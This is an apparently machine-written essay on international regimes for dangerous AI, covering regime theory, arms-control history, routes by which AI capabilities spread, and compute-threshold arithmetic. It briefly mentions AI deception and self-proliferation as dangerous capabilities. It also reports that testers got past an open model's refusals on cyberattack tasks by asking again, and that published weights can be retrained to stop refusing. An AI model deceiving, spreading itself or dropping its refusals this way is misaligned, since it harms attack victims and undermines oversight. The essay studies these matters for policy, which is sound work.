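# How International Regimes for Dangerous AI Capabilities Form and Erode

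## What an international regime is and what counts as a dangerous AI capability

Governments have agreed to restrict weapons since at least 1868, when a group of mostly European states renounced small exploding bullets. Later agreements covered poison gas, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and anti-personnel mines. Some of these restraints have lasted for generations, while others decayed within years. Since about 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence, mostly because they worry about systems that could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. Political scientists call such arrangements international regimes.

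### The four parts of a regime

Most of the field still starts from the definition Krasner (1982) gave in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, around which the expectations of states and other actors converge on one issue. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, which grew up around the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, has all four parts.

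A principle is a belief about facts, causes or what is right. The main principle in the nuclear case is the causal belief that nuclear war becomes more likely as more states acquire the bomb. A norm is a standard of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations. States without nuclear weapons ought not to acquire them. States that have them ought not to help others get them and ought to negotiate towards disarmament. All states may use nuclear energy for peaceful ends. Rules are more specific than norms. For instance, every party without nuclear weapons must open its nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Decision-making procedures are how members make and carry out collective choices. If inspectors suspect a breach, the IAEA's board of 35 states decides whether to find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

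The line between a norm and a rule is blurry, as critics of the definition have complained. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, concede that the distinction is approximate but think it worth keeping. They distinguish the two by how concrete the standard is. A norm is often too general to settle whether a given act violates it, whereas a rule is specific enough for an outsider to check. The nuclear case supports their view. Diplomats have argued for half a century over whether the nuclear powers are honouring their duty to negotiate disarmament, but whether a country has let inspectors into a declared plant is usually a matter of record.

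Krasner also needed the distinction to classify changes in regimes. If members alter a regime's rules or procedures but keep its principles and norms, the change is within the regime. In 1997, for example, the IAEA's board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access in service of the same norm as before. If members abandon the principles and norms, the regime is replaced by another or disappears. A regime can also weaken, when its parts become inconsistent with one another or practice becomes less consistent with them. Krasner's example is the protection of diplomats. Governments that bug embassies weaken that regime, but they do it secretly and so do not challenge its norms. Groups acting with the Iranian government's approval attacked those norms directly when they seized American diplomats.

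The same test applies to changes in any AI agreement. Suppose states had agreed to supervise the training of very large AI systems. Moving the size limit up or down would be a change within the regime, but deciding that governments should not supervise training at all would be a change of the regime.

### Regimes, treaties, organisations and regime complexes

A treaty and a regime can each exist without the other. Levy and colleagues classify regimes by whether they have explicit rules and whether the parties' expectations converge. A classic regime has both. When rules exist on paper but nobody expects anyone to follow them, they call it a dead letter regime, and their example is the series of truce agreements in Bosnia in the 1990s. When expectations converge without a formal text, the regime is tacit, as with the spheres of influence that the superpowers observed after the Second World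 War.

Levy and colleagues look for three signs that behaviour follows the rules: clear violations remain the exception, the parties harmed by a violation appeal to the rules in protest, and violators do not deny that the rules exist. Iran showed the third sign for about two decades, when it defended its uranium enrichment as a right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty even while other members accused it of cheating.

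An organisation, unlike a regime, is a material body with staff, a budget and an address. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspections it now runs. It serves the non-proliferation regime, but much of that regime lies outside it, including the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states that has no treaty.

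Krasner also distinguishes regimes from one-off bargains, which reflect each side's current interests and end when power or interests shift. In a regime, members accept short-term sacrifices because they expect others to do the same later. Scholars have long disputed whether states behave this way. Susan Strange, a political economist whom Krasner quotes, argued that the concept is misleading because so-called regimes collapse as soon as bargaining power or perceived interests change among the states that negotiated them. Levy and colleagues respond with evidence from 1979 to 1984, when relations between East and West deteriorated badly. The non-proliferation regime survived with little damage, while working conditions for foreign journalists, an issue on which the two blocs had never formed a regime, got worse. The comparison is suggestive, but states may form regimes on issues where their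 interests already overlap, and that overlap could explain why the non-proliferation regime survived.

Strange's objection is strongest in security matters. Krasner accepts that no regime can form where each state cares only about its lead over the others, and he cites Robert Jervis's observation that security has produced few regimes compared with trade or finance. The prospects of an AI regime therefore depend partly on how far governments treat AI as a contest of that kind.

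Many issues are governed by a regime complex, which *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defines as a set of partly overlapping institutions on one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. The paper examines the ownership of seeds and plant genes. One convention protects the rights of plant breeders, a World Trade Organization agreement sets minimum standards for patents and similar rights, and a UN convention on biodiversity promotes the sharing of profits with the countries where the plants grow. Different officials negotiated these texts in different places, and no rule settles which text prevails when two conflict.

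Raustiala and Victor expected this to lead states to shop for the forum that favours them. Negotiators would use broad language to cover the inconsistencies, and governments would then work out what it means in practice. New rules would also have to fit around those already in force. International work on AI looks similar. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists OECD principles, a UNESCO recommendation, a G7 code of conduct, a UN advisory body and a Council of Europe framework convention, all dating from 2019 to 2024.

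### Two accounts of how agreement comes about

In *Creating Regimes* (1998), Oran Young, a political scientist who worked mainly on environmental and Arctic agreements, divides the making of a regime into agenda formation, negotiation and operationalisation. During agenda formation, somebody raises an issue, people settle on a way of describing it, and governments come to give it priority. Negotiation runs from there to agreement on specific terms. (Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) called this stage "institutional choice".) Levy and colleagues note that two decades or more often pass before states agree on terms. Operationalisation covers everything needed to put the agreement into practice, such as national laws, a secretariat, money and review procedures.

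Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how norms spread from one state to the next. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divides a norm's life cycle into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed individuals and groups, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a first set of states. Once enough states have adopted the norm, it passes a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which others adopt it quickly and largely because their peers have. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and no longer debate it.

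Women's suffrage illustrates the pattern. Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no domestic suffrage movement. Today hardly anyone discusses whether women should vote.

Whether a norm reaches its tipping point depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to a ban on them. By the same reasoning, the critical states for a norm about the most advanced AI would be the few in which companies build it.

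A case can fit one of the two accounts and not the other. The norm of women's suffrage cascaded before any international rule or organisation had taken it up. The reverse also happens, when diplomats set up a treaty and a secretariat for a standard that few governments sincerely accept.

Neither model contains a phase of decline. Finnemore and Sikkink do say that many norms never reach the tipping point, and that an established norm may become the standard that newer norms compete against. Young (1982) had earlier named three pressures that change existing regimes: internal contradictions, shifts in underlying power, and outside forces. These are separate from the stages of formation. Later scholars added to the life cycle a phase in which norms weaken or disappear.

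### Dangerous capabilities, and what a rule can attach to

Almost every proposal for AI uses the same few technical terms. A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model or train it further. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the file. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the label passes to new models every few months.

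Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data would come to 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators care about this number because capability has tended to rise with it.

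A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause mass harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list that includes cyberattack, deception, manipulation, weapons acquisition, long-term planning, AI development and self-proliferation, in which a system spreads copies of itself. Several of these are harmless or useful most of the time, such as long-term planning in a logistics firm's software. The concern is that they could enable serious harm if a malicious user exploits them or the system no longer does what its operators intend.

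So a government that wants to prevent the harm has to decide whether its rule should restrict an input, a model, a capability shown in tests, or a use. Proposals differ mainly in which of these they restrict.

Inputs are the chips and the computation. The United States regulated the first in 2022, when it introduced controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would regulate the second by forbidding anyone to train a model with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips are comparatively easy to count and withhold because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Computation, however, is only a proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, developers need less of it to reach the same capability, and Heim and Koessler, two researchers in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, would revise any threshold as often as every couple of months. Experts also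 disagree on whether to count only the main training run or to include the computation used to improve the model later and to run it.

A rule can instead attach duties to the model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does this for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act uses a compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, only to identify which models the duties cover. It doesn't forbid companies to train models above that threshold, which is easy to miss because a ban could use the same number.

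Rules on capabilities target the danger more directly. Under a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, also in that review, developers would continue or pause depending on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. This requires reliable tests, but small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) warned that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Righetti, another author in the review, argues that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology will probably not help a novice make a weapon, but one that can answer them may not be much help either. He prefers tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could do the work with AI assistance. Miotti and Wasil object to making governments prove danger and want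 developers to produce evidence of safety instead.

The last option is to restrict only how people use chips, models and capabilities. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A binding version of that statement would be a rule on use. Governments may find such a rule the easiest of the four to accept, because they would give up no technology. But it also offers the least warning of a violation, because a state that decides to break it already has everything it needs.

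## How weapons regimes have formed

A government can decide alone what it wants to restrict, but getting other governments to accept the same rule is harder. Political scientists disagree about why governments accept such rules. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) sorts the explanations into three schools, based on whether they emphasize power, interests or knowledge.

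### Power, interest and knowledge

The power explanation starts from the free-rider problem. A regime often benefits states that did nothing to create it, so each state has a reason to let others do the work. A state that is much larger than the rest gains enough from a regime to pay for the negotiations, inspectors and inducements itself. Scholars call this the theory of hegemonic stability. It predicts that strong regimes appear when one state dominates and decay when its lead shrinks.

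Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, considers the dominant-power theory incomplete because it explains only the supply of regimes. It also fits some facts badly. Regimes often change well after the balance of power has changed, and some last longer than others on the same issue. There were also far more regimes in the 1980s than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain supposedly dominated. Keohane asks why governments demand regimes when they could make a separate deal on each question as it comes up.

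His answer borrows from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase showed that parties whose actions harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient result if the law settles who is liable, everyone has perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions, and a regime can help with each. An inspectorate, for example, tells every member what the others are doing, more cheaply than each could find out alone. Standing rules save members from starting every negotiation from scratch. The interest explanation therefore predicts that regimes will form where governments could gain from a deal but are held back by mistrust or the cost of bargaining. It predicts failure where every possible deal would leave at least one essential member worse off than no deal would.

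Power still matters in Keohane's account, because a strong state can worsen a weaker state's alternatives to joining a regime before the talks begin. If the strong state threatens to cut off aid and the weaker state then joins, Keohane counts that as a choice made under constraint. Explanations based on power and on choice are therefore often hard to tell apart in practice.

Both also assume that governments know what they want. Haas (1992) points out in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* that on technical questions they often don't. Governments then turn to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Unlike pressure groups, Haas argues, such experts would withdraw from the debate if findings undermined their beliefs about causes. In disputes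 over whaling, the scientists who studied whales met this test, but the industry's managers and the environmental lobby did not. The knowledge explanation predicts that regimes form where experts in several countries agree and have access to their governments, and that the terms follow the experts' ideas. Haas concedes that the experts' influence depends heavily on how power is distributed among states.

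Shocks help explain when regimes form. Haas observes that it often takes a crisis to break official habits, because in a crisis leaders no longer know which policy serves them or who their allies are. Some of the scholars he draws on expect leaders to then defer to anyone with credible technical advice, while others expect them to take only advice that suits their existing aims. Finnemore and Sikkink add that wars and depressions discredit the ideas of the losing side and make room for new ones. An observer could not use these accounts to predict which shocks will lead to a regime.

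### How a norm cascades

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, campaigners play the role that experts play in Haas's. Their classic example of a norm entrepreneur is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders at the time treated captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could spare medical staff and still win. Finnemore and Sikkink think empathy and conviction explain such people's motives better than material gain does, though they stress that norm entrepreneurs calculate carefully how to achieve their goals.

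Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and a description of the issue that connects it to something people already condemn. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. According to research that Finnemore and Sikkink cite, campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and the link between cause and injury is short.

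The tipping point is the weakest part of the theory. Finnemore and Sikkink say that a cascade rarely begins before about one third of all states have adopted the norm. They derive this from past cases and admit that nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. Their two examples, women's suffrage and the ban on anti-personnel landmines, are thin evidence for a general rule because there are only two and scholars identified the thresholds afterwards. In the landmine case, about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997, and some 120 signed the treaty in Ottawa that December. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" it that month, but the treaty did not reach the 40 ratifications it needed until September 1998.)

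Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest locating the critical mass by the number of ratifications a treaty needs to take effect. That number varies widely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required 43, about a third of the UN's members when it took effect in 1970. The landmine treaty required about a fifth, the Biological Weapons Convention about a sixth, and the protocol on blinding lasers about a ninth.

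Which states join usually matters more than how many, since a count gives Luxembourg and Russia the same weight. The drafters of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention therefore required the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to ratify each treaty before it could take effect. France and Britain, both producers of landmines, decided to support the landmine ban in mid-1997, shortly after the number of supporters had passed one third of all states. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether the number of supporters or the backing of these two producers set off the cascade. A state's moral standing can also make it influential, as when South Africa's support for the ban under Nelson Mandela swayed other African governments.

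Finnemore and Sikkink argue that later states rush to join because they want to belong and be seen as legitimate, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Legitimacy also matters at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it.

### Four weapons cases

The table gives dates for the main attempts. The time taken runs from the first proposal for each agreement to the day it took effect.

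| Agreement | First proposal | Leading actors | Text agreed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | United States | never | never | – |
| IAEA statute | 1953 | United States | 1956 | 1957 | under 4 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | Ireland, then the United States and the Soviet Union | 1968 | 1970 | over 11 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | Britain, then the United States and the Soviet Union | 1971 | 1975 | under 7 years |
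| Protocol on blinding lasers | 1986 | Sweden, Switzerland and the Red Cross | 1995 | 1998 | nearly 12 years |
| Landmine ban | 1992 | Campaign groups and Canada | 1997 | 1999 | over 6 years |

Norms did not clearly spread faster over time in these few cases, although Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that they were doing so by the end of the twentieth century.

**Nuclear weapons.** In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers had worked out the core of the scheme. They reasoned that inspectors could not reliably police national plants, because the same plants could make fuel or bombs. Baruch added punishments that no state could veto. The United States would give up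 its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterwards. At the end of 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

This failure is a serious problem for the simple power explanation. The United States had the largest economy in the world and the only atomic bombs, and it offered to supply a regime. Hiroshima had also been an enormous shock, and expert advice had shaped the proposal. Keohane's condition accounts for the result better, because the Soviet Union, an essential member, expected to be worse off inside the regime than outside it. Under the plan it would have opened its territory and stopped its weapons programme while the United States still had a stockpile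 and the knowledge to rebuild it.

The IAEA succeeded with a much smaller bargain. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Countries that wanted reactors would get help, and suppliers would get some assurance that it would not be used to make bombs. States kept their own plants, and the existing nuclear powers gave up no weapons. The agency's creation supports the interest explanation, although its early inspections covered little.

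Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly backed the idea unanimously. But serious drafting began only when the superpowers took up the idea. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, led President Johnson to set up a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons, which recommended a much stronger American effort to stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union then argued over an American plan to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, including West Germany. After the United States dropped that plan, the two governments submitted identical draft treaties in August 1967. States without nuclear weapons pressed for a commitment to disarmament and got what Gibbons (2021) calls a "watered down" promise to negotiate in good faith.

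In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) use both power and interest to explain how the regime formed. The superpowers had seen new nuclear states disrupt their alliances, so they colluded to coerce holdouts, somewhat like firms in a cartel. Because coercing every state would have taken too much effort, they also offered a bargain good enough that most states complied willingly, which left only a few to pressure. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in the negotiating record and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out or cheated.

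That explanation differs from hegemonic stability, since two rivals supplied the regime together. Smith (1987), in *Explaining the non-proliferation regime*, had already called the NPT system an anomaly for the theories of the time. Ideas also contributed. No government had experienced a war between nuclear powers, so leaders had to rely on theories and models. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the shared idea of nuclear arms control largely to a community of American experts. This account better explains why Washington and Moscow came to see arms control as a common interest than why Nigeria or Sweden signed the NPT.

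**Biological weapons.** A 1925 protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their possession. In August 1968, Britain proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, which many states valued more. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Scientists including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons and would lose most if poorer countries acquired a cheap substitute. The Soviet Union insisted on treating chemical and biological weapons together until March 1971. By August, the two superpowers had submitted identical draft treaties. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

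The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western officials doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory.

The convention fits Keohane's theory poorly, because it supplied almost no information about what other governments were doing, which he thinks is one of the main things governments want from a regime. The knowledge explanation does better, because experts helped the US government redefine its interest. Power explains the timing of the final text, which came only after the superpowers had agreed. The United States had already disarmed, so it gave up little by accepting a treaty without verification, and the treaty might restrain others. The Soviet Union gave up even less,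 because it went on to build a vast secret programme.

**Blinding lasers.** Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. From 1989 to 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts, who examined how the lasers worked and how sudden permanent blindness affects people. The United States resisted a ban. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised several American laser programmes, and members of Congress joined the critics. By then a Chinese firm was offering a blinding laser for sale. That September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind permanently. States adopted a protocol banning such weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and soon afterwards the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that the army had been preparing to field. The protocol took effect in July 1998.

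No mass blinding had preceded the ban on blinding lasers, so the case counts against any theory that requires a disaster. The case also counts against the idea that dominant states must lead, though the conference worked by consensus and could not have adopted the protocol over American opposition. It best fits the knowledge explanation. Doctors could describe the injury precisely before many people had suffered it, and the weapon causes the injury directly, which fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account of which norms succeed. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, so armies kept laser rangefinders, targeting lasers and devices that dazzle temporarily.

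**Landmines.** Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Diplomats took up the issue in the UN forum that also adopted the laser protocol, but in May 1996 its members agreed only on modest restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised his guests at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them back to sign a full ban within fourteen months. Governments that wanted a ban then negotiated it outside the UN forum, which required consensus, so that no opponent could block it. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it and withdrew. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

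The landmine ban is the hardest of the four cases for the power explanation. The United States was then more dominant than any state had been for generations, yet it could not stop a treaty it opposed and did not join. Two years earlier, it had secured the outcome it wanted when members made the NPT permanent. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that American dominance allowed Washington to entrench a regime that many considered unjust. But the power explanation does predict the landmine ban's limits, since Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out, leaving very large stockpiles outside the treaty.

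The ban still helped people, because landmines do most of their harm near where soldiers lay them. Cambodia or Mozambique benefited from clearing its own fields, whatever China did. Finnemore and Sikkink also see an effect on the United States, which felt obliged to explain why it needed mines in Korea and would not have had to without a norm. The case gives less support to Haas, since the campaigners were more like what he calls a social movement than a community of experts.

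### Do states give up only weapons they do not value?

Sceptics argue that bans have succeeded because governments never much wanted the weapons they banned. The laser protocol did not ban the lasers that armies used every day. Most signatories of the landmine ban could manage without mines, while the United States, which thought it needed them in Korea, did not join. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union, which valued biological weapons, signed the convention against them but did not give them up.

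The objection is circular, though, if the only evidence that a state did not value a weapon is that it gave the weapon up. It needs evidence from before the ban, and that evidence is mixed. In the American biological programme, trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that the weapons could work over wide areas, which was partly why American advisers worried about other countries acquiring them. Washington therefore placed a low value on biological weapons because it had other weapons and because other countries might copy its programme, not because it thought they were useless.

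The NPT is the strongest evidence against the sceptics. Sweden spent years working towards a bomb before it joined. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975 under heavy American pressure. Membership offered access to nuclear technology and some assurance about other countries' nuclear programmes, and for allies such as South Korea it also protected the relationship with Washington. According to Gibbons, the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons has grown stronger with time, and the governments that have defied it in recent decades, such as North Korea's and Syria's, break other international norms as well. But none of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises has disarmed. A more defensible version of the sceptics' objection, close to Keohane's theory, is that states give up a valuable weapon only when they get something worth more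 in return or face a penalty for keeping it. If governments come to see frontier AI as decisive for their security, the bargaining and coercion behind the NPT are a better guide to what an agreement would take than the campaign against landmines.

Campaigners can also change how much a government values a weapon. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of past wars concluding that anti-personnel mines had rarely made much military difference, and a group of retired American generals publicly endorsed a ban. Finland resisted the mine ban treaty for years because it relied on mines to defend its long border with Russia. It joined in 2012, when nearly every other member of the European Union already belonged, and left in January 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

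## What changes when the controlled thing is software

When Finland left the landmine ban, it had no anti-personnel mines, because it had destroyed about a million after joining. Replacing them would take factories, money and time. A government that had deleted an AI model could restore it in hours by copying the file from anyone who had kept it. Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons often point to such differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics' objections include that AI has uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private actors do much of the research, and that it develops fast and unpredictably. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

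### Five ways a capability spreads

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope U-235, as roughly enough for a first weapon. Making either takes large industrial plants. A state that gives away a kilogram has a kilogram less, and inspectors can weigh the material, seal it and take it away. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. An AI capability can reach a new owner in five ways, each of which works differently for fissile material.

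A developer can publish a model's weights online. The United States exported highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel under Eisenhower's programme, but it knew who the recipients were and later brought some of the fuel home. Nobody keeps a list of everyone who has a downloaded file. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) therefore calls the release of weights irreversible. The developer also loses the ability to monitor or ban users, and anyone with the file can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

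A thief can steal software by copying it, which leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within a month the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments attribute to North Korea, had used one of them to disable more than 200,000 computers.

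Soviet spies also copied nuclear secrets, taking bomb designs out of Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, concludes that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let the key ideas of an AI project leak, leaving rivals close behind. This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists protecting model weights as one of three levers for non-proliferation, and why *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for research on protecting algorithmic secrets as well.

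A developer can train a weak model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to turn a small LLaMA model into a passable assistant. The weaker model rarely gains all of the stronger one's abilities, but its developer saves much of the cost of working out how to produce them. Nuclear technology has no real equivalent, since a customer who buys electricity from a reactor gets no plutonium. A company that sells access to its model can block suspicious accounts, but a customer collecting training data may look much like any other heavy user.

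**Independent rediscovery.** In the 1960s a weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from public sources. Their design was credible, but they could not build it without plutonium. With software, a working design is most of the product. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973, which his employer kept secret. Three researchers at MIT found the same method in 1977 and published it. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model along with its method.

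**Falling training cost.** Chips become cheaper and training methods improve, so a given capability costs less each year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Uranium enrichment has become cheaper too, because modern centrifuges use a few per cent of the electricity that the older diffusion plants needed. But a bomb still takes kilograms of material, and nobody has established a comparable minimum for training an AI model. Some worrying models needed relatively little compute from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its GPT-3 language model at around the same time. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools might help someone develop a biological weapon.

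Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Withholding chips makes it harder to train a rival model, but it does far less to stop someone from running a model whose weights have been published or stolen, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. By August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year or less earlier, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

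### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers have carefully measured only the first of these routes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that, on this index, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's leading open model. This test is generous to open models, because the open model only has to win in 5% of statistical resamplings. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

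Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, where the danger is more direct. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models. Safeguards hardly got in the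 way. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the test, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

| Measurement | Published | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
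| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The table does not show a clear trend. AISI found the gap in cyber narrowing, while Epoch AI found the general gap slightly wider than before. Epoch AI's October figure for cyber, based on the newer GLM-5.3, is at the top of AISI's range. These groups used different tests, so the differences may mean little.

The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so those models never enter the comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it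 came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

The testing conditions also add uncertainty. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and its staff made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The newsletter Interconnects notes that standard tests give a model only basic tools, not the software its developers train it to use. None of these cyber results measures the lag in biology. Even if the true lag were double AISI's upper figure, it would be about 14 months, while the fastest agreement in the previous section's table took more than three years.

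### How fast a compute threshold decays

An actor who has to train its own model waits longer, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how long. Suppose a capability first needs C FLOP of training compute, and an actor can afford only B. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor g every year, then after t years it has fallen to C/gᵗ. The actor catches up when that equals B, so

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g).

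Having a much smaller budget delays an actor only a little, because the time depends on the logarithm of the budget. At g = 3, an actor with a tenth of another's budget arrives only 2.1 years later. If the actor's budget also grows by a factor of h a year, the time shortens to ln(C/B) / ln(gh).

| g | C/B = 100, fixed budget | C/B = 100, budget doubles yearly | C/B = 10,000, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
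| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |

The figure of 3 goes back to a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so an actor with a hundredth of the compute would wait between 2.5 and 7.9 years to reach the same performance.

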